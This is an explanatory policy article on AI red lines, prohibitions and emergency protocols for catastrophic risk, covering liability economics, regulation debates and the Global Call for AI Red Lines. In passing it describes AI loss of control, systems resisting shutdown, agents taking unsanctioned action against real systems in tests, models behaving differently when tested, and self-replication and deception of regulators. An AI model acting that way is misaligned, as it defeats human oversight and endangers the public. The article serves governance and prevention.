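# Red lines, prohibitions and emergency protocols for catastrophic AI risk

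## What red lines, prohibitions and emergency protocols are

Red lines, prohibitions and emergency protocols are three tools for dealing with artificial intelligence (AI) that could cause a disaster. A red line is a limit, stated in advance, that an AI system, its developer or its user must not cross, whatever the expected benefit. A prohibition is a red line that lawmakers or states have written into a binding law or treaty, with a penalty for breaking it. An emergency protocol sets out in advance who will detect, verify, report and contain a serious AI incident, and who will make decisions during it.

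Scientists draw a red line when, for example, they publish a declaration that no AI system may copy itself onto other computers without a person's approval. The rule becomes a prohibition if a parliament enacts it and sets a fine for developers whose systems break it. If a cloud-computing company finds an AI system running unauthorised copies of itself on rented servers, its staff also need an emergency protocol, which specifies whom to call and which machines to switch off.

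Red lines and emergency protocols for AI both draw on older fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces red lines to humanitarian law and arms control. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat certain risks as intolerable, whereas ordinary safety regulation estimates risks and reduces them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of how ready the US federal government was for AI emergencies, borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where planners prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. The best-known appeal for international limits, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, dates from September 2025.

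Limits and emergency plans depend on each other. In December 2025 the policy organisation The Future Society gathered 76 experts in London to discuss which AI risks nobody should accept. Its record of the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), treats incidents and near misses as the evidence from which governments learn where a limit belongs and whether events are moving towards it. Response teams in turn need agreed limits to know when to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response. A threshold here is a measurable value, such as a test result or an amount of computation, that triggers a duty when a system reaches it.

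Some frameworks set a warning threshold before the red line. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. In this framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work on it proceeds. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's further development or release.

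### Kinds of limit

A use-based limit forbids people from doing something with AI, while a capability-based limit forbids building or releasing a system that can do a specified dangerous thing. People have proposed both kinds of rule for images of child sexual abuse. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, offers a use-based rule that nobody may create such images with an AI system, even if the system is technically able to produce them. Experts at the London meeting discussed a capability-based rule that nobody may publicly deploy an advanced system able to produce them. The police can enforce the use-based rule only after someone has broken it, whereas the capability-based rule requires a test before release.

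Lawmakers have mostly targeted uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) lists 127 prohibitions from jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models, the models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Ninety prohibitions target a use, 24 a capability, and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result regardless of design or intent. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones; the rest are in guidance, strategies or unpassed bills. The count excludes the United States, China and everything military, so it is a poor guide to what countries that develop frontier models have forbidden.

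A limit can also apply to a system's behaviour. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), members of an expert council on AI give the example of an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, which must not spy on people through webcams even when spying would help it fulfil a user's legitimate request. A ban on certain uses would miss this case because the user has not misused anything. The agent may still be able to operate a webcam, as long as it never spies with one.

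The OECD-hosted essay proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within such limits, much as nuclear plant operators must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before starting up a plant. It concedes that developers "probably" cannot do this for many systems based on large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. If applied strictly, a behavioural red line with a duty of proof would therefore keep many of today's products off the market. Supporters accept this, arguing that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection against, and that developers who cannot meet it should change their designs.

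Limits on development apply even earlier, to the people and methods that produce AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text for states, would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, to prevent dangerous systems from being built. Inspectors checking compliance have to establish what researchers are working on without prying into everything else, which is a different task from testing a product.

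Finally, limits may be voluntary or binding. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen AI developers signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, are voluntary. The European Union's ban on public social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct or character, is law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, falls somewhere in between. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it legally requires every large frontier developer to write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, and then to follow it.

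### Catastrophic risk and near-term harm

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or irreversible loss of human control. Near-term harm is harm that existing AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud or abusive imagery. Red lines can address either, and the bans on social scoring and abuse images address near-term harm.

Legal thresholds for catastrophic risk are lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A bad industrial accident would meet that threshold. The OECD's definition of a "serious incident" has a lower threshold still, covering death or serious harm to health, as well as serious violations of human rights. People who want rules for severe AI harms may therefore have different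 events in mind.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) identifies cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for bioweapons and loss of human control as the main routes to catastrophe. Discussions of red lines usually group chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons with biological ones.

Making a pathogen or a nerve agent has required years of training and access to a good laboratory. An AI system that gives clear step-by-step instructions could supply part of the expertise an untrained attacker lacks. Specialists call this added ability "uplift". In a cyberattack on power grids, water systems or financial networks, an AI system could find unknown software flaws and exploit them faster than defenders can repair them.

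Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as when many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. Attacks with weapons or malicious software normally begin with a person who wants to do harm, but loss of control doesn't require one. Such attacks and loss of control can overlap. In July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems during tests.

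### Four questions about any limit

A limit's practical value depends on what exactly it forbids, who can check compliance, what happens after a breach, and who has agreed to it.

Red lines are hard to word. According to the World Economic Forum article, a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and universal. The rule "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" prohibits something obviously unacceptable, but it is unclear because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Jackson and colleagues find the same problem in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify the right danger but give an enforcer nothing to measure.

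However, participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less closely it matches the underlying risk. A score on a named test is exact, for example, but a system may become more dangerous in ways the test does not cover. One participant, who had worked at a frontier laboratory, still saw some value in that rigidity and called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

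Governments also address loss of control in different ways, and Schwab and colleagues found four. Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and for real-time kill switches, while India asks for human approval of critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice calls for a process that can end in an obligation not to proceed. The four have no common trigger, so a system could breach one and comply with the others.

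Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It is the weakest part of existing law, at least outside the two leading countries. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. Among those that do, most rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent name an outside monitor. Absolute bans, the closest legal equivalent to red lines, are less likely than conditional ones to have a detection mechanism, and 27 of the 39 have none.

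Testing is the obvious way to tell whether a model has crossed a capability-based limit, but it is getting harder. The newest models are saturating standard capability tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish a model from a more capable successor. A threshold tied to such a test stops giving useful warning. Somani and colleagues add that a model may behave differently during testing than in real use, in which case even a hard test can mislead.

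A breach may lead to a fine, a forced withdrawal, a halt to development, or no consequence at all. A fine is a weak deterrent in the worst cases because it would come after people had irreversibly lost control of AI. Acting before the harm requires a body with the skill to test models and the power to stop them. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, eleven have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's European AI Office can act on what it finds.

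Finally, limits differ in who has signed up to them. Companies in the United States and China build most of the frontier models, so a limit that omits either country leaves a large part of the frontier uncovered, however many other governments endorse it. Other governments still have an interest in these limits, because models can harm them even when they can neither license nor tax the makers.

### The six steps of an emergency protocol

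Published schemes divide the work differently. China's guidelines for generative AI services, for instance, begin with prevention and monitoring, before anything has gone wrong. Once an incident is under way, a protocol has to settle six steps:

1. Detect: the developer, a user or whoever runs the computers notices that a system is acting dangerously or that someone is misusing it.
2. Verify: technical staff establish whether the incident is real, what is causing it and how far it has spread.
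3. Notify: the developer tells the responsible authority within a fixed time, and the authority warns others at risk.
4. Contain: operators stop the incident from spreading, for example by cutting the system off from networks or computing power.
5. Decide: officials or executives with the authority to do so choose any costlier measures, such as closing a service that the public relies on, and later judge when to lift them.
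6. Recover: operators remove the cause and restore services, and investigators review what happened so that the plan improves.

Responding quickly to a detected incident conflicts with taking time to verify it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas an AI malfunction could spread across connected networks in minutes and may be hard to trace to its source. Staff who wait until they are certain may miss the period when the malfunction is easy to contain.

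Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are measured in hours or days. Senate Bill 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These reports help a government organise a wider response, but they come too late for the first containment of a fast incident, which the developer or the operator of the computers has to carry out. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) also proposes a 24-hour limit, with emergency phone lines open at all hours and a government agency coordinating any containment that is still necessary.

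Containment comes before the larger decisions because some of it can be automatic. For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges, which are set up beforehand, trip without debate and reset quickly. For a system that resists, he wants measures that escalate under explicit authorisation, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, in the most extreme case, cutting electricity. Such a power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so the protocol must specify beforehand who may order it. He also warns against lifting containment before someone has removed the threat, since the original danger would return. His scheme is a preliminary proposal for events without precedent.

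Analysts at Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, argue that states would probably take too long to respond to an AI crisis if they had to improvise completely. They want international bodies to keep draft commitments ready for particular situations, such as the use of an AI-enabled biological weapon, so that governments can act without first agreeing on a comprehensive treaty. Governments would still need the political will to use them.

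Readiness depends on practice as well as a written plan. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether a country's emergency plan covers AI and whether its agencies have explicit arrangements for working together. It also considers exercises with an AI scenario and real incidents that the authorities have handled since 2024.

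## The argument for hard limits, compared with regulating present harms

Most safety regulation responds to harm after it occurs. A product hurts someone, investigators find the cause, a court awards damages and the regulator tightens its requirements. People who want hard limits on AI think this process fails for catastrophes because nobody may be able to correct the mistake afterwards, the company responsible could not pay for the damage, and competing companies will argue their way around any requirement that leaves room for judgement.

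### Losses that nobody can undo

Trial and error is a sound policy only if people and institutions survive each error and can try again. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction or "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". After either outcome, nobody could use what the error had taught them.

Engineers in other dangerous industries partly replace trial and error with calculation. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole. The method works if engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. They cannot yet do so for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings, and researchers have few methods for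 estimating the probability of catastrophic scenarios. Because a regulator can neither safely wait for an accident nor calculate the risk of one, the cautious choice is to forbid the dangerous step.

The same lack of numbers makes it hard to show that a particular system is dangerous enough to forbid. Only the worst outcomes are irreversible in the sense that they rule out trial and error. Legislators could still learn from an accident just large enough to count as catastrophic under California's Senate Bill 53. The argument therefore supports limits on systems that might cause extinction or a permanent loss of control much more strongly than limits on everything the law calls catastrophic.

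### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

Liability normally deters harm without a regulator, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed how this fails when a firm is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the full damages. Such a firm can lose no more than its assets, so it treats any larger liability as equal to them. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

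In the model, a firm takes care at a cost of x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises. An accident causes a loss of L, and the firm has assets of y. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss:

x + p(x)L

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If the firm is also neutral towards risk and its assets are smaller than the loss, it minimises a different sum:

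x + p(x)y

Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion runs a 0.1 percent risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm to others is $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its expected liability is 0.1 percent of that, or $10 million, which is 1 percent of the expected harm.

This distorts how much the developer spends on safety. A $50 million measure that halved the risk would spare the public $500 million in expected harm but save the developer only $5 million in expected liability. A developer guided by liability alone would refuse it, although the benefit is ten times the cost. It also distorts the decision to run the project. If the developer spends nothing on safety, it gains from any project that earns it more than $10 million, while society gains only if the benefit exceeds $1 billion. Shavell (2005) finds the same two distortions in a model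 of individuals and expects many of the conclusions to apply to firms.

Negligence law, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take due care, gives developers a somewhat stronger incentive to reduce risk than strict liability does, because a careful firm escapes liability. Suppose the risk-halving measure costs $8 million and courts regard it as due care. Under strict liability, the developer declines the measure because it would reduce expected liability by only $5 million. Under negligence, the developer adopts it because doing so removes the full $10 million. If the measure cost $50 million, the developer would decline it under either rule.

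*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which limited assets can lead to too much care rather than too little. One reason is that victims can no longer claim money already spent on safety. At a 0.1 percent risk, however, this discounts each dollar of safety spending by a tenth of a cent, far too little to close a hundredfold gap. A more serious limitation is that the calculation includes only money, while executives may also fear for their reputations, freedom or lives.

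Shavell weighs several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a minimum-asset requirement. Fairly priced insurance would charge the developer a premium equal to the expected harm, here $1 billion, so the developer would run only projects worth at least that much. But the insurer would need to be able to pay $1,000 billion, or it would be judgment-proof too. It would also have to observe how careful the developer was, because otherwise a fully insured firm would have no financial reason to take care. A minimum-asset requirement would shut out careful firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for an actual disaster.

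Direct safety regulation forces firms to take particular precautions, provided the regulator knows which ones to require. Shavell argues that firms would still be too willing to take up the risky activity, because they pay for the precautions but not for the remaining expected harm. A prohibition prevents this by removing the choice, but it also stops projects whose benefits would exceed the expected harm. Shavell does not call for bans in general, and suggests that a combination of remedies would work best.

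### Fixed rules and case-by-case standards

Legislators can write a legal duty as a rule, which fixes its content in advance, or as a standard, which leaves a court or regulator to decide later what the law required. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because legislators must work out the right answer beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because people have to predict how a court will judge their conduct, and the court then has to judge it. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply find out what a rule means for them.

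For a catastrophe, timing matters more than these drawbacks. A court that decides what reasonable care meant after an irreversible disaster is too late to protect its victims. A regulator could apply a standard before release, but it would be exposed to competitive pressure. If two developers with similar models may each release only when the risk is "acceptable", each knows the other may release first, so each has a reason to read an ambiguous test result as acceptable and to press the regulator to agree. Under a rule against releasing any model that completes a specified dangerous task, the test result settles the matter, and each developer knows that its rival is bound by the same test.

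A rule is harder to bargain away than a standard, but developers can still weaken or avoid it. They can lobby over its wording before it becomes law, build models that stop just short of the line, or persuade a government to repeal it by arguing that a foreign rival has no such rule. Rules also prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some dangerous conduct. Legislators may accept prohibiting a lot of harmless conduct to prevent extinction, but they still have to define the line, which is difficult.

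### Why present harms suit other tools

The harms that AI systems already cause usually leave time and evidence for correction. Suppose the same $10 billion developer sells a screening tool that wrongly rejects 10,000 loan applicants a year, costing each of them $10,000. The developer can afford the $100 million annual total, so it bears the full cost if every applicant finds out and wins in court. With so many cases, an auditor can measure the error rate, compare it across groups of applicants, and check whether a fix has worked.

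*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool, made by the health software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis it was supposed to predict. Such a failure can harm patients irreparably, but a hospital can detect it in their outcomes and stop using the tool.

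On Kaplow's account, the frequency of present harms favours rules over standards, because legislators do the extra drafting work once and the rule is then easier to apply each time. The better reason for standards is that lending, hiring and medicine differ so much that one detailed rule would often give the wrong result. A court can adapt a standard to the case, and a higher court can correct its errors.

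Money cannot repair some present harms, and a ban can make more sense than an audit for these. Damages cannot undo the circulation of child abuse images, and Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans several existing uses of AI outright. The right form of regulation depends on whether the harm is repairable and the wrongdoer can pay for it, which only partly matches the distinction between present and future harms.

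### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh questions the distinction between catastrophic risk and present harms. In the usual, "decisive" account, a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources for a badly chosen goal, destroys humanity's prospects. In her "accumulative" account, smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an unrecoverable collapse. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), made the related argument that present AI harms can worsen other existential risks.

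Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, criminals have built attack networks from insecure household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments absorbed in crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

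One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies depend on one another far more closely, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. Another objection is that such interactions are too complex to predict. She accepts that they are complex and says governments should monitor that complexity. These replies make the pathway conceivable but do not show that it is likely. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

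If Kasirzadeh is right, red lines alone are not enough to prevent catastrophe. No single deepfake or biased decision would be catastrophic enough to cross one, and a court that compensated each victim would not account for the damage to public trust. It would also be hard to hold one firm liable for a collapse to which hundreds had contributed. She therefore proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track risks across the banking system. In her scenario, laws against present harms would also help to prevent catastrophe. A hard limit could still matter, because the final shock is a cyberattack that a capability-based prohibition might prevent.

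### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic AI risk. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expect its effects on society to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. If they are right, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse by aggravating the inequality that new technologies tend to bring.

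Kapoor and Narayanan developed the policy argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers did not expect, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products. They argue that an intervention needs stronger justification the more it anticipates harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal democratic procedure.

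Their practical objection is that a ban would not hold. Nuclear non-proliferation has worked to a degree because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The core techniques of AI are widely known, and by their estimate, publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To keep a capability scarce for longer, governments would have to license models and restrict open-weight releases, which anyone can download and run. They might end up controlling what researchers publish. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

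Kapoor and Narayanan also point to restrictions on encryption that the US government had to abandon. It limited exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory access for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. When computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, by contrast, defenders responded by fixing flaws faster, making software safer and rewarding people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan propose guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

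In all of their successful examples, defenders could recover from the harm, so the examples do not answer the argument from irreversibility. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that does not show AI will stay continuous with past technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because AI is abnormal and it would be too dangerous for Western countries to slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

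The objection about burdening the wrong people is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A developer is a third party when a criminal misuses its model, but it is among those responsible when its own agents attack real systems during a test, as in the cases disclosed in July 2026.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that limiting access to advanced systems may help in the short run and that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare. They also acknowledge that the US federal government has so far done little to build resilience and is not well known for competence at the coordination it requires. A delay of a few months has little value unless hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems. The case for resilience is therefore stronger against a prohibition that stands alone than against one that buys time for other work. It also does not count against rules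 for existing harms, since, as a notice in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, observes, their argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or job losses.

### Precaution and the enforcement of existing law

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which would forbid any step that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance because every option carries risks. Banning a technology, for example, can lead to the deaths of people it would have saved. But Sunstein thought regulators could reasonably guard against a catastrophic outcome when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, as long as they also considered the downsides of doing so. The most dangerous AI systems plausibly fall within this exception because their risks are hard to estimate, as Jackson and colleagues describe. His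 general objection still applies to broad bans on systems whose dangers are smaller or better understood.

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for common international safeguards. Matthias Spielkamp, managing director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on. In a news-agency report published by the Swiss financial news site cash.ch, he said the world was losing control of those companies rather than of the technology. He said the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. He predicted that the companies' recklessness would soon stop if executives faced prison and the companies faced fines in the billions.

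He is surely right that prosecutors can move faster than treaty negotiators. Prison, which is among the criminal penalties Shavell lists as remedies, also solves part of the judgment-proof problem, because a prison sentence is not limited by a company's assets. By contrast, a $10 billion fine would use up all the assets of the developer in the worked example and still equal only 1 percent of the damage.

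Existing law has gaps as well. Computer intrusion offences commonly depend on what a person knew or intended, but an AI agent may break into a system without anyone at the developer intending it. Most of the capability-based prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted are not in binding law, so governments cannot yet enforce them. Enforcement in Europe and America would also do little about a system that a developer elsewhere trains and uses in its own country. But governments can prosecute under existing law while they negotiate new limits, and a treaty would need national enforcement anyway.

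### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics accept that catastrophe is possible but think talking about it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords also warned policymakers against distraction, though the House of Lords did not rule out catastrophic risks. The article itself treats the problem as one of global inequality, arguing that wealthy countries worry about future suffering while overlooking harms elsewhere, such as the misinformation that troubled Kenya even before chatbots.

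*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a direct reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One version of the claim holds that such talk creates hype and investment, which crowd out work on real harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that the release of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm, and adds that more investment need not mean less attention to present harms. It grants that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from those harms.

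Experiments can test one part of the dispute, whether warnings of catastrophe make individuals care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in a single newspaper style, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

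Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines in scale points. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted figures allow for the many comparisons in the project, which had 69 hypotheses registered in advance.

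| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
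| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing existential harm. Only one result suggests that they distracted participants from immediate harms, a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of those harms in the second study. After adjustment, the P value for that fall was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 puts the true effect there between about −0.2 and +0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than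 existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Ministers, research funders and editors have limited time and money and might neglect present harms even if the public does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, therefore takes the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present harms, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted from them.

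Campaigners for hard limits may have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. Drawing on earlier evidence and their own test of messages with 1,063 respondents, they report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

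## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. Its organisers launched it on 22 September 2025, as heads of state gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. The short text warns of engineered pandemics, loss of human control, disinformation and mass unemployment, so people on either side of the dispute over whether to prioritise present or future harms could sign it. The campaign built on the work of Chinese and Western scientists who had drawn up red lines eighteen months earlier.

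### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI researchers from China and the West to discuss catastrophic risks. Four computer scientists started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026): Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets five limits:

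- Replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should make people substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
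- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system can do, even if it never does it. The limit on power seeking covers behaviour, and the limit on weapons covers the help a system gives users. The deception limit protects the others, because a regulator can't enforce them against a system that reliably hides how close it is to crossing them.

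The scientists also described how governments could enforce the red lines. Each government would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to use testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. International auditors would check each country's rules, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, but this did not commit China to anything.

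The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcement and emergency preparedness, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the participants asked developers to prove to their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing dialogue. The news site Futurism found the statement detailed about what to do but relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the scientists said they expected attackers with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year.

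### Who signed the call

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started the campaign with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* records that more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed by the launch. By July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

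All four founders of IDAIS signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. The signatory organisations include the Chinese developer Z.ai but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

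No national government has signed the call. The former presidents who signed can help the campaign reach officials, but they cannot commit their countries to a treaty, and the employees who signed cannot commit their companies.

### A demand for limits without a list of them

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for red lines that are "clear and verifiable", with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It says the lines should build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The text does not specify any red lines. In the campaign website's FAQ, the organisers give ten examples, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI that passes itself off as human. They add that the campaign endorses none of them in particular, and that scientists and diplomats will have to define the lines together.

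This choice made a broad coalition possible. Each item on a list of prohibitions would have given somebody a reason not to sign. The organisers also considered using the word "extinction" but left it out because they believed most of the former heads of state and organisations would refuse to sign. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they regard as a step towards most of the worst outcomes and as easier for policymakers to grasp.

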